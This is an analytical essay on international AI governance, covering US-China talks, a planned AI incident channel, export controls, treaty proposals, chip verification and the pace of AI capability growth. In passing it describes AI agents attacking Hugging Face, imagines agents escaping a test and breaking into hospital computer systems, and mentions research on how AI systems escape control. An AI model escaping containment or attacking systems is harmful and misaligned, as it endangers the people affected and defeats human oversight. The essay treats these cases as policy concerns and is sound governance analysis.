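At the United Nations, each step has followed more clearly from the last. In September 2024 its members promised, in a broader agreement on digital technology, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly set out the terms for both. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence each year but do not recommend policies or cover military uses. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against.

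Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the Bletchley governments' report, has also co-chaired the UN panel, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Expertise has therefore passed from one process to the other. The UN panel answers to far more countries, but it does not commit them to more, because governments have agreed to receive its findings but not to act on them.

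China prefers the UN to the Western-led groups. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to keep talking to the US, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. In July 2026 China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg counts 29 countries in it, none of them a major Western democracy.

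The result is several groups with different members. The US belongs to the institute network, China leads its own organisation, and neither has joined the other's group. They still meet at the summits and the UN, but a frontier AI agreement that binds both countries would probably have to begin between the two.

### Talks that had to start again

The US and China have begun talks on AI twice. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. American diplomats and White House staff raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round of these talks.

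A narrower promise followed in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little, because the US had already adopted that policy, no known Chinese plan would have had to change, and neither side could check the other's command system. But China had not said this jointly with the US before, and the two governments had at least agreed on wording that both would publish.

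Biden left office two months later, and talks under President Trump began through a different route. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to improve communication about AI risks. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

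The 2026 talks used a different forum and different departments from the Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials had led. The trade consultations have the advantage of meeting often, and the New York round was the eighth. But they also tie the AI talks to a trade truce that runs only until 10 January 2027, so a collapse over tariffs could end the AI talks too.

Later that week Xi visited Washington, and the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. It is a bigger commitment than the Geneva talks because the governments must keep it running, not just meet. It is less clear that the earlier talks led to it. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, which gave both governments a fresh reason to want warnings. But they had already agreed in May to improve communication, so the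 attack cannot explain the whole process.

### Two accounts of the same promises

The US and China published separate texts in September, and neither set of talks in the autumn produced a joint one. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the key passages from both. These passages are almost the same sentence by sentence, which suggests that negotiators had agreed on the wording.

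One difference between the U.S. and Chinese texts is the name they use for the technology. The White House text always refers to "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI in general. It also reports that the two sides agreed to use that name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The mismatch may be harmless, but the two governments will eventually have to define what their channel covers.

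Their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ much more:

| Promise | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | The two countries have established it; next exchange by November | The two sides agree to establish it; next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump, in a television interview | Not mentioned |
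| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in a television interview | Not mentioned |
| AI under human control (November) | Bessent's military promise is the nearest equivalent | Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure it |

The Chinese column for November is based on Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the Chinese government's website. Its only sentence on AI presents human control as something Xi called for, not something the leaders agreed on. The article does not mention the channel or the dialogue.

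Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought there should be at least minimum guardrails on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong AI regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders' positions more as a contrast than as a common policy.

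The military promise could be the most important of these, because it would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to other uses of force. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent giving two versions of it in one interview. He said that humans must take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The first version is broader and might prevent an air defence system from choosing its own targets, while the second would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

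Voice of America reported that the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments published it. It isn't clear that the later promise came from the 2024 statement. Roytburg points out that the phrase Xi used about human control in September closely resembled what several speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. A phrase that widely used is poor evidence that one agreement shaped the next.

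### Are the channel and the dialogue working?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the dialogue as something the two countries were setting up, according to Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026). He also gave the fullest description of its purpose, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

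Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and officials may count that as the exchange. By early December, there was no public sign that experts had held a separate session or that the incident channel was in use. Governments can set up a telephone line without announcing it, so the lack of public signs is only weak evidence that nothing has happened.

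The channel's rules are just as uncertain. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into American hospitals' computer systems, a quick call from Beijing could help Washington see that this was an accident and not an attack. But by calling, Beijing would also admit a failure and might reveal what the agents can do, so it would be tempted to wait.

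That temptation also makes the channel a possible test of trust. Agreeing to have one is easy, so it is little evidence that either government can be trusted. Using it to report an embarrassing failure before the other side finds out would be stronger evidence. The record of an older line is not encouraging. The two countries' defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, which suggests that they know the existing arrangements are not enough.

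### Chips and copied models

While they talked about shared risks, American officials kept trying to slow China's progress in AI. Their main tool is export controls, which restrict the sale of the advanced chips that companies need to train and run large models. New measures have often come close to the meetings:

| Meeting | American measure |
|---|---|
| Biden and Xi agree to AI talks, 15 November 2023 | Wider limits on AI chips, 17 October |
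| Talks in Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Some licences to supply Huawei revoked, 7 May |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, 16 November 2024 | New limits on advanced memory chips and chipmaking tools, 2 December |
| Washington summit, 23–25 September 2026 | Six Chinese companies accused of copying models, 8 September |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | Tighter limits on AI chips, including those in data centres abroad, 16 November |

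The dates do not show that Washington timed its measures to fit the diplomacy, because it has revised the controls so often that some revisions were bound to fall near a meeting. It has also loosened them at times, and now allows licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is less powerful than the company's best chip. None of these measures stopped a meeting. Bessent said in November that competition would not affect the military promise, and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

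The controls may do more to limit what the talks can achieve than to prevent them. Roytburg reports that loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators already expected in July that Washington would tighten them further, and thought this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If Beijing expects new restrictions whatever it does, it gains less by showing restraint. Because China cannot buy the best chips, it could also see a limit on training as designed to keep it in second place, like the Washington treaty's smaller quota for the Japanese navy.

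An American official could reply, much as Amodei does, that the lead allows the United States to show restraint. But making American caution easier does little to persuade China to accept a limit. The controls may also become less useful in bargaining. Bessent reported that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own supply, although he thought it was many years behind.

The dispute over copying affects the talks more directly. American officials accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Around the time of the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September three American security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot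 and Alibaba. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

These accusations make the planned exchange on testing harder. To explain how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, a government may have to reveal some of what the model can do and how its safeguards work. Officials who believe the other side is already copying American models will want to share as little as possible. Coe and Vaynman found a similar problem with arms inspections. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw more room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity and on crisis procedures. For example, a government can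 give a useful warning that an agent has escaped without describing how it was built.

### Foundations or pomp

Optimists value the agreements' working arrangements more than their wording. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September agreements on working-level contact and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Fudan University (2026) also credited the May summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that officials should get used to talking to each other before they need to. On that view, even a dull meeting has some value, because officials will know whom to call in an emergency.

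Sceptics note that neither the US nor China has given up much. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) found more pomp than substance in the September visit. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already seen an "uncertain promise" in the channels announced in May. Sceptics can also point to Trump's post on the morning of the September summit, which said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

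George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the United States and China begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because early results can create more trust than a fight over AI or chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Beijing experiment gives a reason to doubt this approach, because going from soybean sales to limits on AI would be a larger jump than the one made by the groups that jumped to a high stake.

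The optimists have the better case on multilateral cooperation, where the institutes have kept testing models together after governments lost interest in the original purpose. The sceptics have the stronger case so far on the US and China. The Geneva talks left no institution for the next administration to use, and the promises made in Shenzhen are vaguer than those made in Washington two months earlier. The strongest sign of progress is that the May promise to communicate led to a more specific one in September, but officials have yet to show that they can carry it out. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

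## What would make an early AI agreement a basis for the next one?

If the American and Chinese governments get their incident channel working, it will give them practice in talking to each other. But a limit on AI development would also require each government to know roughly where the other's advanced chips are and to have some way to check what those chips are doing. Several proposals describe first steps that could provide both.

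### What the first stage has to produce

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval for those above 10²². Because neither government would sign this today, the researchers also outlined a path to it in stages.

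First, the two leaders declare that neither country will start an AI-driven cyberattack on the other's power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems, and both countries begin tracking chips. Next, the countries tell each other in confidence once a year what their most consequential AI systems can do and where their data centres are, and give notice of large training runs. Only then do they negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. After the limits take effect, the world works on making superintelligence safe before building it.

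An inventory of data centres would be the most useful product of the early stages. Each government can check the other's declarations against its own satellite pictures for a year or two before anything depends on their accuracy. SALT II similarly gave the superpowers their first agreed list of weapons. The promise about cyberattacks would give later agreements much less to build on, because it is hard to tell who launched an attack or whether AI was involved.

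Countries could also start a treaty without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that public safety institutes examine every model above a computing threshold during its development. Governments would have to pause any model whose risks the institutes found unacceptable. Countries could begin some of the work before signing by auditing companies' security, making cloud providers identify their customers, and requiring incident reports. That would produce trained auditors and a record of harm, which might persuade politicians that they need the treaty.

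Deciding on a pause is difficult for an institute. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with its own thresholds, and it would be worse for a government if the evidence against its leading company came from abroad.

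The institutes would also need to accept one another's findings, since each may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Their joint exercises have begun to produce the common procedures they would need. But China is outside the network, so a conditional treaty would need Chinese testers to join those exercises early. Researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work.

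Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a joint project might speed up AI in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant something harmful. They judge that research on verification and work on common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, carry less of these risks than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. Tests for weapons-related abilities, for instance, can reveal what a government knows about weapons.

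Officials seem to be starting with testing. Bessent expects the US and China to exchange testing methods in their dialogue. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings article (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), also makes testing a central topic. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because describing a general method is safer than examining a model together. But tests of what a model can do don't provide the evidence about a country's activities that a limit requires.

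Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. In 1974, the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they brought it into force only in 1990, after each side had seen the measuring equipment work and they had agreed on new rules for checking compliance. A similar project on AI chips would have to guard against a hidden flaw that let one side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

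### What outsiders can check now

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the buildings that house them are large and use a lot of power. Most proposals therefore start with computing. The table draws on the assessments by Scher, Scholefield, Bucknall and their colleagues.

| Activity | How outsiders can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
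| Building a large data centre | Satellite and infrared images; electricity use | Small or disguised sites |
| Making and selling chips | Sales records; customs and financial data | Chips already sold; smuggling |
| Renting computing power for a large training run | Reports from cloud providers | Developers that own their chips; providers that do not cooperate |
| Using chips to train a new model instead of running an old one | Inspectors with continuing physical access | Remote methods are immature; inspectors may learn secrets |
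| Research on better algorithms | Interviews; whistleblowers | Some of it needs few chips |
| Modifying a model after downloading it | No dependable method | Copies are beyond the developer's control |

Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible method and devices built into chips the least feasible. Governments can therefore find most large facilities now, but they cannot yet verify remotely what the chips inside are doing. Scher and colleagues note that an owner could refuse to install the software that reports on a chip's use, which is one reason they want inspectors on site.

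They would also allow clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. An H100 can manage about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴. But researchers keep finding more efficient methods, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in eight months a year later, and in less than three months the year after that. To keep the original protection, the parties would have to cut the permitted cluster to about five chips and then to one.

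This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on algorithms, the hardest part of their plan to check. They think this restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a government that wanted to cheat could forbid these people from talking to inspectors, or have them work on permitted projects during the day and banned ones at night.

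There is a good case for working on verification before limits. Negotiators can change a threshold in a day, but inspectors, secure equipment and a reliable register of chips take years to prepare, and every unrecorded sale in the meantime makes the register less complete. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought large secret government data centres probably did not exist yet, so an early inventory would have less to find. The record of arms control also favours this order. The Biological Weapons Convention began with a ban and never acquired inspectors, whereas the superpowers spent years monitoring each other's missiles before they agreed to destroy any.

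Verification work does not by itself slow AI development, and it creates political problems. A list of Chinese data centres would help American officials enforce their export controls, so Beijing may see a request for one as an attempt to hold China back. Inspections also raise the conflict between transparency and security that has defeated many arms agreements. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a partial answer based on the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. An AI inspector's equipment could likewise report how much computing a training run used without revealing anything about the model.

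### How would the parties loosen or leave a limit?

A government may accept a limit more readily if it can see how the limit will end. The ozone negotiators began with research and added restrictions later, once they knew more. AI technology moves much faster, so Finke recommends that governments instead restrict training at once and decide later when to relax the restrictions.

Under Finke's plan, the agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation works out the conditions under which further development would be safe, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The members then have to agree to those conditions. If they cannot, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. The first period therefore produces the organisation, a draft of the next agreement, and five years of evidence on how safety research fares under a limit.

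If the limit has a fixed end date, developers can spend the last year or two preparing to race, much as CFC producers raised their output before the Montreal Protocol. Conditions for relaxing the limit are also hard to choose. If the parties relaxed it after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. And because an extension requires agreement, a government that has stopped worrying about AI can end the limit by refusing to extend it. A rule that kept the limit in force until everyone agreed to lift it would prevent this, but fewer governments would sign an agreement that included it.

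The proposals differ most on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters, to protect the remaining members from it. The longer notice is a better basis for the next agreement if everybody accepts it, but few governments would agree to give up most of their AI hardware in order to leave. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

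### Is step-by-step diplomacy too slow?

The main objection to all these plans is that AI will advance a lot while each agreement is being negotiated. METR measures progress by an AI model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of largely software tasks. If an agreement takes twelve months to negotiate, time horizons would grow roughly tenfold (3.3 doublings) in that time. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. At this rate, the best models would reach about seven working weeks after one agreement and well over a working year after two.

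Past intervals between agreements look much worse on this scale:

| Interval | Length | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit to the promise of an incident channel, 2026 | About 4 months | 2.3 times |
| A one-year negotiation | 12 months | 10 times |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol, 1985–1987 | 30 months | About 300 times |
| NPT to SALT I, 1968–1972 | 47 months | About 8,000 times |

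The last two rows are not forecasts, since the trend may not continue for that long. The one-year figure is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, which would put yearly growth between about 8 and 13 times. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace an error that large equals only about four months of progress.

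Tenfold growth in time horizons does not mean tenfold growth in danger. The tasks used to measure them are mostly software work and are much "cleaner" than real jobs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Progress is slower on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Some tenfold increases are also harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

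Danger also depends on who can use a model, how well its safeguards work, whether it does what its makers intend, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model with a ten-hour horizon that anyone can download and modify may be more dangerous than a closely guarded one with a hundred-hour horizon. Risk could also rise abruptly as horizons lengthen. Ten doublings might add little risk of a certain kind, and the next might give a model a new ability, such as running most of an AI company's research. The arithmetic therefore shows how quickly models can change during a negotiation, but not how soon they will become dangerous.

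Some of the delay is avoidable. Governments can work on verification while they draft a limit. They can also agree in advance on how to tighten the terms, as the Montreal Protocol's members did, so that the treaty may need only one slow negotiation. Under MIRI's plan, a technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change would last 30 days unless the governing council objected. Scher and colleagues also give members five days to answer a complaint, half the maximum allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

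An early limit could also help by slowing AI progress while diplomats negotiate. If it only slowed the doubling of time horizons from every 3.6 months to every 7.2, they would grow about threefold during a one-year negotiation instead of tenfold. This is the strongest reason not to delay limits until verification is ready. A temporary limit on the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect, would allow more time to develop better checks even if it had some gaps.

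### What if one side expects to win?

Step-by-step cooperation depends partly on each side having a stake in later rounds. A government that expects AI to bring it lasting dominance may think there will be no later rounds. In a reply to critics of its proposed treaty, MIRI accepts that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could succeed before anyone stopped it. Other countries that noticed might try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted this would work, they might abandon the agreement and race as well.

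In the repeated game described earlier, a small chance of winning outright can be enough to make cheating pay. A player who cheats gains a third of a dollar at once and loses a third in every later round. With four more rounds expected, the loss comes to $1.33, so cheating does not pay. But if cheating also brings a 10 per cent chance of winning outright, which would end the game and be worth $10 more than continued cooperation, the expected gain rises to $1.33. The expected loss falls to $1.20 because a winner escapes the punishment, so cheating pays. If the chance of winning is only 5 per cent, the expected gain is $0.83 and the expected loss is $1.27, so cheating does not pay.

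Verification can make that difference. If the other side would detect and stop a dash in half of all cases, a 10 per cent chance becomes 5 per cent. MIRI proposes lowering the chance further by controlling the supply of chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies dominate the supply of the memory the processors need. A country outside the coalition would therefore struggle to replace its chips as they wore out.

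That answer works much better against outsiders than against the US or China, which already have the most chips. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving existing chips in use makes a sudden breakout quicker, and that destroying them might add a decade to the time a country would need to break out. They mention other ways to restrain the main parties, such as switches that would let each country shut down the other's clusters, or moving important data centres to third countries. These would make a breakout much harder, but they would leave each country more exposed to the other than either government has come close to accepting.

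The threat of force might also deter a dash, and Scher and colleagues' draft allows military strikes as a last resort. Barnett and Scher examine a world in which fear of sabotage keeps AI development slow without a treaty. They think this world has a high risk of war and is stable only if countries can see each other's projects clearly. A clause allowing strikes has the same weakness, since a government with poor information could attack a country that was complying.

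Another reply is that winning is worth less to a government that expects to lose control of whatever it builds. If it fears this enough, it will see winning as a loss. MIRI relies heavily on this argument. But the argument persuades only governments that share the fear, and as of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues thought that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Shared research on how AI systems escape control might do more to change that than further promises, because both governments would see the same evidence.

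### Talks, a crisis or a halt first?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the US and China to begin with regular exchanges between technical experts, and to keep bargaining out of them. Each government would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, and neither would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow, but only after a gradual process had restored some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva talks failed partly because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

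MacCarthy and Schonander also cite people who would ask for more at the start. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for some constraints on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the talks to define red lines for cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation.

The purely technical exchange is the easiest to start and would probably survive a trade dispute better than a bargain would. But each side does only what it would have done anyway, so the exchange is a weak test of trust. Before the two sides can agree on red lines, the experts will have to ask for something harder to give, such as notice of a training run or access to a data centre.

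Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London policy institute, doubt that patient talks will get that far. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that the US has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through an international agreement, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Cold War tensions had blocked binding rules on nuclear accidents, but governments agreed on them after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The financial crisis of 2007–08 likewise led to new international rules for banks.

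A crisis does not always have this effect. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack disrupted British hospitals and led Britain to reorganise its defences, but it produced little international regulation. COVID-19 killed millions of people worldwide, yet governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and left most of the new pandemic agreement weak. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and suitable institutions already exist.

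The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met few of these conditions. An American company's agents carried it out, so other governments could treat it as an American failure. A larger incident might do more to bring the US and China together, but it might also look like a hostile act by one of them.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare now by drafting treaties with the main obligations settled, agreeing on red lines, and giving safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency. They cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which governments could adopt fairly quickly because a full American-led draft had been ready for years. The response to Chernobyl supports the same advice. Negotiators finished a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, and they could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published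 the year before the disaster.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a crisis, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also argue that a halt gets harder to enforce once somebody has trained such a model. Inspectors would then have to control the running of existing models as well as prevent new training, and models run on many more chips and in many more places than they are trained. A crisis severe enough to make governments want a halt might therefore come after the easiest time to enforce one.

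This is a serious problem for the crisis-first view, but it does not create the political will that a halt requires. Until that will exists, much of the useful work is the same whether the next agreement follows patient talks, a disaster or a change of mind in Washington and Beijing. Somebody has to locate the chips, develop ways to check their use that both governments trust, and write terms they could sign at short notice. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably object to some of this, since they want the dialogue to avoid arms control and binding treaties. But a joint experiment on checking chips would commit neither government to a limit, and it would fit their format of technical experts working on a narrow problem.
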